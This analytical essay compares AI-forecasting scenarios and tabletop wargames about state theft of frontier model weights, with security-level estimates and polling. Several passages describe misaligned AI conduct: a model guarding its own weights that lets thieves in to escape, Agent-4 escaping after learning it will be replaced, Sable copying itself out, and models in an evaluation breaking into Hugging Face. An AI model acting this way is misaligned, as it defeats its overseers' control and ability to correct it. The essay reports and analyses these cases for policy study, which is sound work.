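In both Clymer's story and the 2026 scenario, a model becomes good enough at security to keep foreign spies out, and after that the company is safe from theft only as long as the model is loyal. RAND's security levels don't capture this risk well, because they rank attackers by their people, time and money. A thief with modest resources could get past excellent defences if the model running them was trying to escape. Both stories assume, however, that a company would let one model guard its own weights without an independent check that could catch it misbehaving.

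### Escapes without a thief

In other scenarios, the model escapes on its own instead of being stolen by spies. Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, from May 2025, departs from *AI 2027* in mid-2026, when AI systems with no human oversight begin to copy themselves from computer to computer. His version of Agent-4, described in *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, discovers in October 2027 that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer model, then escapes openly.

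Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also describe an escape in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company called Galvanic trains a model named Sable, which copies itself to outside computers without help from any foreign government. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on which country has the weights, and adding a Chinese theft to the story would only distract from it.

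Kokotajlo's own first scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), has no stolen model either. It stops in 2026, before AI systems take over much of AI research. In *AI 2027*, too, the worst a thief can do in early 2025 is steal algorithmic secrets, and the weights become a major target only when a model can speed up the thief's own research. A reader who doubts that AI will soon speed up AI research therefore has less reason to expect theft for that purpose, but might still expect a theft like the Mossad's, since an intelligence agency could want a model for military work.

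The table compares the thefts that these writers describe or fear.

| Work and timing | Thief | Target | Noticed? | Response | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (2024): already under way | China | Methods for building AGI | Probably only later | Discovery helps bring about a government project | China stays competitive |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024): on the eve of an intelligence explosion | China, possibly other states | A model that can automate AI research | Perhaps, through intelligence reports | America races ahead with less caution | America's lead disappears |
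| Clymer (2025): late 2025 | Israel | U2.5 and earlier models | No sign of it | None | None on the race |
| Clymer (2025): early 2026 | Israel, with U3's help | A compressed copy of U3 | No | None | U3 spreads to Israel, China and Russia |
| *AI 2027* (2025): February 2027 | China | Agent-2 | Yes, the same morning | Tighter security, failed cyberattacks, military moves | China stays close behind |
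| AI Futures Project (2026): early 2027 | China | Agent-2 | Yes | Government staff and security rules at three companies | China closes much of the gap |
| AI Futures Project (2026): October 2027 | China, with Agent-4's help | Agent-4 | No | America pools computing power after seeing China's progress | China briefly leads |

### Do these writers support each other?

Aschenbrenner, Clymer and the two AI Futures teams all expect that a determined state can get past a leading AI company's security, usually with an insider's help, and that the thief can soon use what it steals. They differ over who the thief is, what it wants and whether anyone notices the theft. Most of them had talked to each other or built on each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

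The AI Futures Project deliberately kept the dates of *AI 2027* in its 2026 scenario, to avoid changing too many things at once. China therefore steals Agent-2 in early 2027 in both, and the matching dates are no evidence about when a theft is likely. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested that readers treat the original timeline as about an 80th-percentile fast scenario, faster than he and most of the team expected. At most, the 2026 scenario shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland still found such a theft plausible that year. The author was surprised that his ending came out so close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He couldn't tell whether the similarity reflected something about the world or his own lack of imagination, and he admitted taking the idea of a treaty-enforcing AI from the original.

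Ånestrand's scenario also has the same history as *AI 2027* up to mid-2026, when Chinese intelligence is already planning to steal OpenBrain's weights. A theft later in his timeline would build on that plan.

Clymer published two months before *AI 2027*, so he didn't copy the finished scenario, but he thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen, two of its writers, for conversations that inspired his story. They may have learned from him too, since Alexander names Clymer as a predecessor, along with Rudolf Laine, who wrote *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*. Clymer's story and the 2026 scenario both thank the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, so the idea of a model that lets spies in may have passed between their writers through mutual acquaintances. Clymer's choice of Israel as the thief is more informative than the features his story shares with the others, because he had discussed these futures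 with Kokotajlo and Larsen and still didn't think the thief had to be China.

Aschenbrenner is the most plausible independent source for the theft in *AI 2027*, because he wrote first and argued from the companies' poor security rather than telling a story. Even so, he and Kokotajlo were at OpenAI until the spring of 2024, and work on *AI 2027* began that summer, just after Aschenbrenner's essays came out. He recommended RAND's report on securing weights as the best public source on the subject, and *AI 2027* uses that report's security levels. These works contain many thefts but perhaps only two separate judgements that a state will steal a leading American model, both from people who had recently left OpenAI and relied on the RAND report.

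## What do players in tabletop exercises do about theft?

A scenario writer decides both whether someone tries to steal a model and whether the attempt succeeds. In a tabletop exercise, a player chooses whether to try, and the facilitator running it usually decides whether the attempt succeeds. Exercises could therefore be a useful check on the scenarios, if players choose theft without prompting and the facilitator has good reasons for letting it succeed.

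Three exercises have public accounts detailed enough to compare. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game from Cambridge and Oxford, every team has a score for its hacking power. The AI Futures Project runs the exercise that informed *AI 2027*. One player's account of a later session describes missile strikes on data centres but no stolen model. In one of the crises RAND stages for officials, the players consider taking a model from China.

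### How a team steals in Intelligence Rising

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the game Intelligence Rising. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), tried out an early role-play with two Oxford colleagues in July 2017, and work on Intelligence Rising began in 2018. At first the game had almost no rules, but in 2019 the designers spent five days in Oxford giving it a structure. It moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic. The game now has five versions, including an educational board game, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page.

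Two teams play states, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Google and Baidu. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort across a technology tree, a chart showing which AI advances depend on which others. The teams commit to their choices without seeing each other's, and the facilitator resolves them all at once.

In the online version, the technology tree has one lane for AI that models language and the world, and another for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. Teams advance through the levels, and at level four they can build one of two kinds of "radically transformative" AI, either a single system that pursues its own goals or a broad collection of AI services. Each team also has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power, which affect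 whether its policy actions succeed and change as a result of those actions.

Suppose the Chinese team wants Google's best model. Policy actions are open-ended, so the team can write that it will hack Google's servers or bribe a Google engineer to copy the files. A company can try the same against a rival, and any team can choose sabotage instead of theft. If the Chinese team keeps the action secret, the facilitator privately decides whether the theft succeeds, taking the team's cyber power and budget into account. The facilitator also decides whether anyone notices, because Google's players know only what the facilitator tells them.

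The rules count spying as one of a team's two policy actions each turn, which leaves only one for something else, such as a treaty offer or a new regulation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this limit creates an "attention economy". Real governments don't face this choice, because their spies can work while their diplomats negotiate. But the rules also make theft faster than it would be in reality, because a team can decide to steal a model and have it by the end of the same turn, without first spending years getting people into the right jobs.

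The value of a successful theft, and the course of the game after it, can also depend on whether the facilitator moves the team up a level on the technology tree, where levels measure what a team can build. If the team moves up, it has in effect gained Google's algorithmic secrets as well as its model. If it can use the stolen model but stays on its old level, the theft is closer to one of weights alone.

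### What the facilitators learned from 43 games

Avin and two other designers, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, ran 43 games lasting almost 200 hours in total between September 2020 and July 2024. Their co-author Alexander Saeri, who wasn't one of the facilitators, then led them through a structured review. They agreed on three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept coming up, and how running the games had changed their own views. Each facilitator reread notes on the games they had run and listed answers alone. The three then put their answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped them and labelled the groups.

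Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the critical role of cybersecurity in AI development among the recurring themes, along with international agreements, challenges to their robustness, and unexpected crises that change the course of a game. The designers clearly expected spying, since espionage and cyber operations was one of eleven themes that facilitators could rank by prominence on a form after a game. People who play states and AI companies seem to think readily of hacking each other.

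This method is a sensible way to collect lessons but a poor way to count thefts. The facilitators filled in the form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games, but for many of the rest they relied on memory, sometimes going back four years. A hacking success rate calculated from these records wouldn't mean much, because the facilitators decided which attempts succeeded.

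The form also covered competition for researchers, which is another way to get a rival's secrets. The designers focused on talent when they first explored how power over AI becomes concentrated. In 2019, leading researchers were gathering at DeepMind, Google's AI company, partly because others were already there. By the time of the study, the facilitators considered computing power, which a thief can't copy, a dominant factor in who leads.

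In most of the games, companies developed AI faster than governments could plan for its effects. This was partly because most of the people playing governments responded to problems instead of anticipating them. But it was also partly because the designers had set up the game to produce this result unless governments acted early. A finding about theft would have the same weakness, because someone has to decide in advance how hard it is to steal a model and how much the thief gains.

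Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote the paper. They differed in how they resolved some of the most important events, such as a government nationalising a company or a team building an advanced AI that might not be safe. They also shared lessons between games, so their agreement doesn't amount to three independent observations.

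Most players came by word of mouth among people interested in AI risk, so they weren't a cross-section of officials and executives. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on that risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to, which probably made the moves better informed. But 21 games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. Some players may have joined the eight online games from China, but when the Chinese team decided to hack an American company, it was probably acting on a foreigner's idea of what Beijing would do.

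### The exercise behind AI 2027

Unlike Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project's exercise has someone play the AI, so the model can in principle help a thief or resist one. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen people. Others played the American president and a chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community.

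A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team ran the session. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, whatever the players did. Adler rolled dice to determine his AI's values. Based on the result, he had to put the AI's survival ahead of humanity's good whenever the two conflicted, but he chose how to act on that priority. This setup is a good way to learn what a player would do with a given motive, but it doesn't show how likely a real AI is to have that motive.

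In the wargames that informed *AI 2027*, no AI escaped by letting someone steal its weights, according to one of the scenario's writers. The writer was responding to a reader who asked, after the scenario came out, why Agent-4, the misaligned model that guards OpenBrain's network, didn't let a competitor steal its weights. The reader argued that Agent-4 could have made the theft hard to detect and, if anyone noticed, pointed out that attackers have an advantage over defenders. The writer called this the best objection the team had received and suggested that the players may not have tried it because they lacked imagination, but added that letting a thief in might be riskier for Agent-4 than trying to influence the company's decisions.

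Players in the exercises had not come up with an option that Clymer had already put in a story and that a reader also thought of. So a move that never appears in an exercise may still be a good one, and an organiser who wants to test it may have to suggest it to the players.

A later version of the exercise, called "Optimal China", gave China strong reasons to act boldly by making its leadership competent, deeply worried about AI killing everyone, and unwilling to accept American dominance. The other players acted as they expected the real people to behave. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, and the AI systems won easily. In "Plan A", a version one of the players had played earlier, an unusually competent and worried American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily.

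The player's account of Optimal China doesn't mention any theft. China put its resources into closing the gap in computing power, but it had little to offer an American government and a leading company that weren't afraid of losing control of AI. Copies of the leading company's AI made up about 20% of all the AIs in the game at the start, and slightly more than half at one point. A thief would still have had only their own computers to run the weights on. At one stage, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made each month of chip production in Taiwan more valuable.

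Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. One of the people involved wanted to try again with China pushing harder for a deal early, and didn't mention theft. The late start may also have discouraged theft, because with only nine months left, it would have had to succeed almost at once to give China time to use the model. One session without a theft is weak evidence that China wouldn't attempt one, but it shows that players can imagine a desperate Chinese government and still choose something other than theft.

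These exercises can take more than six hours, yet the facilitator has little time to judge each move. One participant complained that the results of creative strategies seemed to depend on quick, improvised rulings, and thought they had learned about as much from another wargame that took an hour and a half. If a player tries to steal a model, the facilitator has minutes to judge how good the company's security is, whether an insider would cooperate and whether anyone would raise the alarm. Even RAND's specialists disagreed about defending against the strongest attackers.

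The opening scenario influences what players think of doing. *AGI Animals wargame* describes how Sentient Futures, a group concerned with AI and animals, adapted the *AI 2027* exercise. The organisers ran the original once to learn how it worked, then wrote a new opening scenario about animal welfare. In the new version, players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners and funders, and they negotiated over four rounds in three hours. The mechanics came from the original, but the players had much less reason to think about stealing a model.

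### RAND's crisis committees

All the players in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on security, so there is no Chinese team. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion, according to *Infinite Potential*, the report on the Two Moonshots scenario (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). The players receive an account of a crisis that is also meant to signal a further step towards transformative AI. They work out what the crisis means for the United States, discuss the options and recommend a response.

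Theft comes up in Cyber Surprise, a scenario RAND reported on in March 2026. China has the advantage, and players acting as American officials consider acquiring its model or disrupting it. This reverses the roles in *AI 2027*, and American officials who are behind may want a rival's model for the same reason Beijing does there. A writer who assumes that only China would steal is therefore assuming that America will stay ahead, or that it would hold back if it fell behind.

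However, players on a committee can recommend acquiring a model without having to find an insider, get past a monitoring system or run unfamiliar software on their own chips, and no opposing team can catch them. Cyber Surprise is useful evidence that such an option would come up in a discussion like this, but not that the operation would succeed.

Robot Insurgency deals with a different difficulty, that victims of an attack may not know who is responsible. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of the exercise in another *Infinite Potential* report. The committee meets after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, but the players have to work out who is behind it. They favoured very different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many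 also thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it might have spread too far for any effective response.

No one steals a model in Robot Insurgency, but a theft of weights could cause the same confusion. An alarm at a data centre might mean a Chinese operation, an employee copying files to sell, or a model trying to escape. If the organisers tell players that China did it, the players' reactions will look more decisive than those of officials who don't know who is responsible. It has also become more plausible that an AI is responsible since RAND ran the exercise. According to *Red Kraken*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models in a cyber evaluation had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, an online AI community.

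RAND has also tested a situation in which a dangerous ability spreads without a theft. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers dealing with criminals who used a model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company was embarrassing, but ministers could put pressure on it. In the second round, a competing model appeared with the same abilities, few safeguards and weights that anyone could download. The ministers lost the influence they had in the first round.

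For a government trying to stop misuse, this resembles a theft in that someone can run the model without its developer watching or refusing requests. Better guards at the developer's data centre wouldn't have helped. Shamir and colleagues also found that without agreed thresholds, participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding. A theft might cause a similar delay, especially if the first sign were an ambiguous transfer of data.

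### What counts as stealing in each exercise

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise | RAND's Day After AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can attempt a theft | Any state or company team | In principle, governments, companies or the AI | Nobody; players can only recommend one |
| What helps it succeed | Cyber power and budget, at the cost of a policy action | The role's resources and a persuasive plan | Support from the rest of the committee |
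| Who decides the result | The facilitator | The facilitator | Players can judge the prospects, but no opposing team tests them |
| What the victim learns | Whatever the facilitator reveals about a secret action | Whatever the facilitator reveals | There is no opposing team to find out |

A facilitator usually decides whether a theft succeeds, so the number of successful thefts across many games depends heavily on how likely the facilitator thinks each attempt is to work. Suppose a team tries to steal a model once in each of six turns. If the facilitator gives each attempt a 50% chance, the team will succeed at least once in about 98% of games. If the facilitator gives each attempt a 10% chance, that falls to 47%. Running the game hundreds of times would measure these percentages more precisely, but it wouldn't improve the facilitator's estimate of the real chance of getting past a company's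 security.

The exercises that fed into *AI 2027* now follow the scenario's pace, and a member of its team facilitates them. If a theft happens in one of these games and has a similar effect to the one in the story, the facilitator's views may explain both. A facilitator who had never read *AI 2027* would provide a better check, particularly one who had spent a career defending networks.

Forecasters can learn more from players' choices than from the facilitator's rulings, but players don't face prison for spying or have to live through the war that follows. Risky moves also look better than they are in the last round, because the game ends before some of their consequences occur. For both reasons, players may steal more readily than real governments would. But players also lack the spies, secret intelligence and years of preparation that might make a theft look practical to a real government,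 so the overall bias could be in either direction.

More realistic players might reduce these problems without removing them. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND ran ten sessions of Viral Uplift, a scenario about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants, including senior government officials. Such officials should know which options would reach an American president, but they know less about what Chinese leaders would do. In the Red Kraken exercise, which CSIS held with members of Congress in July 2026, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing. This replaced an American's guess about China with a model's interpretation of published doctrine, but that doctrine may not describe what Chinese leaders would do in a secret operation.

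Rich Girven, one of the researchers behind the Infinite Potential series, presents the games as a way to bring structured feedback into a policy field that is "still largely speculative". This aim is reasonable and doesn't require the games to predict anything. An exercise can show officials that they would want to know the culprit before choosing a response, or that they have no plan for a model that anyone can download. It can also reveal, before a real theft happens, that two departments understand the same warning differently.

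A small number of sessions is weak evidence of how players usually respond. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, but the Robot Insurgency report covers only four. If all four groups had recommended retaliation, that could have been luck. Even if groups recommend it only half the time, four in a row would do so about one time in 16. Groups from the same professional circles, given the same briefing, might also all make the same mistake.

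A better way to learn how a theft affects players' decisions is a type of policy game, described by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, that varies the conditions and compares what people decide. An organiser could give 40 groups the same opening crisis, then tell 20 of them, chosen at random, that China has just stolen the leading American model, and tell the other 20 that China has reached the same level through its own research. All the groups would then decide whether to pause an AI that might be unsafe. If both sets of groups refused to pause about equally often, the closeness of the race would probably matter more to players than the theft. If the groups told about a theft refused much more often, the theft itself would be making them less cautious.

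## Why does the theft come when it does, and why only once?

Dean's *Security Forecast* for *AI 2027* estimates how well OpenBrain and DeepCent protect themselves at six dates between December 2024 and December 2027. Those estimates explain why China can steal Agent-2 in February 2027 and why it doesn't steal the weights of any later model. Dean, who also forecast computing power for the project, worked on it part-time for most of its duration, Lifland told AXRP. He had much longer to judge the companies' defences than the facilitator of a tabletop exercise, who has minutes.

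### One scale for weights and another for secrets

To reach a level on Dean's weights scale, a company needs a 95% chance of withstanding that level's attacker for two months. His secrets scale considers the most useful 10 kilobytes of what a company learned in the past month, about five or six pages of text. To reach a level, the company needs a 95% chance of losing no more than a tenth of that. He thinks protecting secrets is much harder than guarding weights. He suggests that in early 2025, a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to get important insights out of a leading American company.

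| Date | OpenBrain: weights | OpenBrain: secrets | DeepCent: weights | DeepCent: secrets | OpenBrain staff with broad access to secrets | How many of them leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Dec 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1,500 | 10 |
| Dec 2026 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Apr 2027 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 300 | 3 |
| Aug 2027 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 200 | 1 |
| Dec 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 | 0 |

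OpenBrain keeps its weights at security level 2 through 2025 because it has little reason to do better. About 1,000 employees use the weights in their daily research, and restricting access would slow the company down. DeepSeek's openly published models are also close behind, which makes secrecy less valuable. In 2026 OpenBrain's models begin to speed up its own research noticeably, so it has more to lose, and it reaches level 3 mainly by restricting the fast connections out of its data centres. Going from level 3 to level 5 takes another year and a great deal of government help, which the theft prompts.

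DeepCent starts with no security for its weights, since Chinese companies publish their best models, but it reaches level 4 weight security before OpenBrain does. Beijing takes charge of China's AI research in mid-2026 and fears American sabotage. By mid-2027 most of China's computing power is at one site, which is easier to guard than data centres spread across the United States. DeepCent is slower to protect its secrets, because until it has Agent-2 it knows little that would help the Americans.

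The schedule is less tidy than its whole numbers make it look, because Dean estimated the levels in decimals and then rounded down. OpenBrain's 3 in April 2027, for example, is a rounded-down 3.8. His text also puts the highest level of secrets security in 2028, but his table has OpenBrain reaching it in December 2027.

The 95% test is also only a rough measure of China's chances. A company at level 3 has failed the test for level 4, so a standard operation by a leading state agency has more than a 5% chance of success. That chance could be 10% or 90%, and the company would still be at level 3. OpenBrain's level in February 2027 therefore makes the theft possible but not necessarily likely.

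A company that only just passes the test has a 95% chance of keeping its weights through each two-month period. If the attackers' chances don't depend on what happened before, it has a 26% chance of losing its weights within a year and a 46% chance within two. In an online discussion of state-proof security, one researcher wanted much stronger protection, with an 80% to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail over two years. Another participant replied that nobody could achieve even 80% over that period.

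### The people behind the numbers

Some of the forecast rests on two polls that Dean cites as unpublished data. The larger one took place on 16 November 2024 at a security workshop at FAR.Labs, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Thirty people took part and 27 answered, choosing between "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". The other took place on Zoom on 23 January 2025 with ten participants, and the answers were probabilities and other numerical estimates. Its response rate was also 90%, so perhaps only nine people answered.

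At the Berkeley workshop, 21 of the 27 participants (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. The participants weren't a random sample of security specialists. They had chosen to spend a day on AI security at a centre for people worried about AI, and somebody who thought the danger exaggerated would have been less likely to come. With a random sample of this size, the share of all security specialists who agree would probably be between 59% and 89%, but that range doesn't account for the bias in who attended, and a bigger workshop that drew the same kinds of people would be just as biased.

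The 78% is the share of people who thought a theft more likely than not, not the probability of a theft. Someone who would have said 55% counts the same as someone who would have said 99%. The figure is also weak evidence about 2027. A participant who thought the chance of a theft over five years was 75%, spread evenly, would put it at about 24% a year, and so should bet against a theft in any particular year. The statement also didn't mention China or require the thief to get the best model.

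The workshop was less united about SL5, the strongest security level. Seventeen of the 27 agreed that no company would voluntarily and successfully reach it without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen disagreed that a government could get a leading developer to SL5 in under six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority and had a budget of over $100 billion. Dean uses this to support his estimate of about a year, but the result is equally consistent with five years.

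Participants in the Zoom session estimated a 41.5% chance that OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this estimate because AI and government involvement both move faster in the story than the participants were assuming, and he had OpenBrain reach SL5 at the end of 2027. It is reasonable to adjust a poll to fit a scenario, but the participants thought this outcome less likely than not, so the end of the schedule depends more on his adjustment than on their answers.

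The same group estimated the chance that 200 top AI researchers on a government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had picked them to avoid this. They gave 51% for an American project and about 32% for a Chinese one. If each researcher were equally likely to be compromised, independently of the others, that would mean about one in 280 researchers was compromised on the American project and about one in 520 on the Chinese one. But so few people answered that one or two with strong views could account for much of the difference between the countries.

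Dean assumes a somewhat higher rate of spies passing on research secrets among OpenBrain's ordinary staff, who are less carefully vetted. His rate starts at 0.5% and peaks at 1% in 2026. He considers the starting figure roughly consistent with the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. The thieves in the story need someone whose credentials open the servers that hold the weights, and a project could have several spies but none with that access.

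### Steal now or wait for something better

In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders must decide in mid-2026 whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model, and they may get only one chance.

As an invented example of that choice, suppose Agent-1 is worth 1 to China, counting everything China would gain from having the model, while Agent-2 is worth 3 and Agent-3 is worth 6. China has an 80% chance of stealing Agent-1 in mid-2026, but it expects its chances to fall as OpenBrain improves its security.

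| Choice | Chance of success | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal Agent-1 in mid-2026 | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wait for Agent-2 in early 2027 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Wait for Agent-3 in spring 2027 | 15% | 6 | 0.9 |

With these numbers, China should wait for Agent-2 and steal that. Waiting is better than stealing Agent-1 as long as the chance of stealing Agent-2 stays above 27%, so China can wait even if OpenBrain's defences improve considerably. It should wait for Agent-3 only if it expects a better than 25% chance of stealing it. In the story, the President's new security requirements are a reason to expect a lower chance, and Beijing steals Agent-2 before they take effect.

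On Dean's schedule, waiting hurts China less than its leaders fear. OpenBrain's security is already at level 3 when they are deciding, and it is still there when they strike. Meanwhile, the number of people leaking OpenBrain's secrets grows, reaching 20 by December 2026. OpenBrain's defences improve sharply only after China has stolen the weights.

If China can try twice, waiting may no longer be the better plan. Suppose an early attempt on Agent-1 lowers its chance of getting Agent-2 later, but not to zero. If the two models' values simply add up, trying early is better than waiting whenever that later chance is above about 23%. For example, a 25% chance at Agent-2 is worth 0.75. Adding the 0.8 for Agent-1 gives 1.55, slightly more than the 1.5 from waiting. So the date of the theft in *AI 2027* depends on the assumption that there will be only one, because China would have started in 2026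 if it had expected to get away with several.

Attackers can generally expect fewer chances after a first attempt. Drawing on his time in Anthropic's security team, Ladish (2024) explains in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the strongest hackers often rely on software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Each use of such a flaw risks exposing it. If the makers then fix it, the attackers may have to spend millions of dollars finding another. An insider whose credentials turn up in an investigation is also unlikely to be useful again. Both arguments assume that the victim notices the theft, and OpenBrain does notice it.

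The date also depends on how fast AI improves. In Lifland's summary for AXRP, China decides to steal the weights because OpenBrain is close to fully automating coding. He also said that moving the main milestones by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed them little even as its forecasts developed. So February 2027 is better understood as "shortly before AI takes over coding" than as a prediction about that month.

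### Why not steal Agent-3 as well?

After *AI 2027* came out, one reader called it naive to assume that China could steal the weights only once or twice. The reader argued that China already has people inside OpenBrain who know its systems, and that it could also try to copy the models by training on their outputs. Dean's two scales don't cover copying from outputs. DeepCent could try this from July 2027 at the latest, when OpenBrain releases the smaller Agent-3-mini to the public.

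One of the scenario's writers largely agreed, replying that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and that the choice of a single theft had been a toss-up. From memory, the writer gave two main reasons for choosing only one. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower. China was also only two or three months behind throughout 2027, so it would have gained too little from another theft to justify the extra cost.

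The slowness of copying is a stronger argument against a second theft than *AI 2027* makes it sound. After the first theft, OpenBrain limits its outside connections so severely that a similar theft of Agent-3 would take more than three months. DeepCent is two months behind, so even if it started copying the model on the day OpenBrain finished it, it would have built something as good by itself about a month before the copy was complete. A second theft isn't worth the trouble as long as copying takes longer than catching up.

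But China seems to have had a lot to gain from a second theft. By August 2027, OpenBrain makes as much progress in two months as researchers without AI help would make in years, and Chinese doves in the story want to steal weights again. If the gap matters as much as both governments think, a quick theft of Agent-4 would be worth an enormous effort.

The case for a single theft therefore depends on whether OpenBrain can keep copying slow. A researcher who commented on *AI 2027* before its release finds the security schedule vaguely plausible, but has become less optimistic about limits on outgoing traffic. Developers seem to be moving towards smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning. Thieves may also be able to compress a model more than *AI 2027* assumes. Both would leave thieves less data to copy, so the limits would delay them less.

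This researcher now expects that China would have stolen at least the results of the later training of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights too. The researcher still finds a single theft plausible, but less likely. The researcher also pointed out that there are few opportunities for theft. OpenBrain builds only three important models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so stealing two would already mean stealing most of them. AI also improves so fast that there is time for only a few operations that each take months.

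In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain still can't guarantee in May 2027, after the theft, that it would stop a billion-dollar operation with a thousand specialists. But American intelligence agencies are confident that inspections and their own spies would warn them if China were preparing one. The plot relies heavily on that confidence, even though the same agencies didn't prevent the theft in February.

Another weakness is that OpenBrain isn't the only target. A theft would teach OpenBrain to protect itself, but its rivals might not learn as quickly, and the story has them adopt only some of the new security measures. This hardly matters in *AI 2027*, because the other American companies are three to nine months behind and DeepCent would gain little from robbing them. But the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the real lead between the top American companies at only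 zero to two months. A thief that had used up its one chance at the leader could steal nearly the same model from the runner-up. Ladish gives a comparable example from the defence industry, in which Chinese hackers got at designs for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies on the project and using them to reach others.

If the story could as easily have had two thefts as one, its later events are less settled than they look. A second theft in September 2027 could have removed the two-month lead shortly before the committee voted on whether to slow down. The 2026 scenario with three American companies includes a second theft, carried out with help from Agent-4, and China briefly takes the lead.

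### How secure are real companies?

In December 2024, Dean placed leading American start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 and thought Google might be at level 3. Ladish had guessed that February that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. He also described rapid improvement. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people in 2022, including him, to a few dozen by the time of his talk. But he doubted that companies would reach level 5 without outside pressure, because he guessed it might take about a third of an AI company's budget, and companies that spent that much would fall behind those that didn't.

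In July 2025, about fifty people from government, industry and research met in Washington. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), which summarises the meeting, many AI companies still had security closer to that of a university or start-up than to the protection given to sensitive national technology. That fits Dean's level 2 for 2025. But the participants were giving their impressions and hadn't inspected any data centres, and the summary doesn't name the companies or place them on RAND's scale. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, co-hosted and funded the meeting. Participants also complained that officials have to rely largely on what companies choose to tell them.

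Companies' statements about their security can be hard to interpret, because a company may set its own standard and then revise it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, required a level of security called ASL-3 as soon as the company couldn't rule out that a model had certain dangerous abilities. In 2025 Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule this out for Claude Opus 4, and announced that the protections were in place. Shortly before, it had narrowed what the standard required against insiders. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's protections met the new version but not the old one, since otherwise it wouldn't have needed the change. He infers this from the timing, and says outsiders have to trust Anthropic quite a bit to rule out that it briefly broke its own policy.

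ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, despite their similar names. RAND's SL3 explicitly covers insiders, so a company can meet a narrower standard of its own without meeting SL3. The difference matters for theft scenarios because in *AI 2027* the attackers get in with an employee's credentials.

These accounts leave open whether any American company has reached the level of security that Dean expects OpenBrain to have by the end of 2026. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences, so an outsider who hears only general complaints could easily underestimate a company that has quietly improved.

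The thief's decision also depends on how fast models improve, and there is better evidence about that. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures it could quantify had been about 65% as fast as in the story. It did not grade the security levels in its published discussion. If everything in the story moved at that speed from its publication in April 2025, the theft would come in early 2028 instead of February 2027. The team also allows for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which would push the theft back further. But the grade covers only 2025, and faster progress in 2026 would bring the date forward.

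A delay doesn't necessarily make the theft less likely. If companies improved their security on Dean's dates but their models arrived a year late, level 5 defences would protect Agent-2 and China would probably fail to steal it. But in his forecast, companies tighten security because their models have become valuable, and the government steps in because China has stolen one. If models improve more slowly, both responses would come later too, and a thief in 2028 might face much the same defences as the thief in the story.

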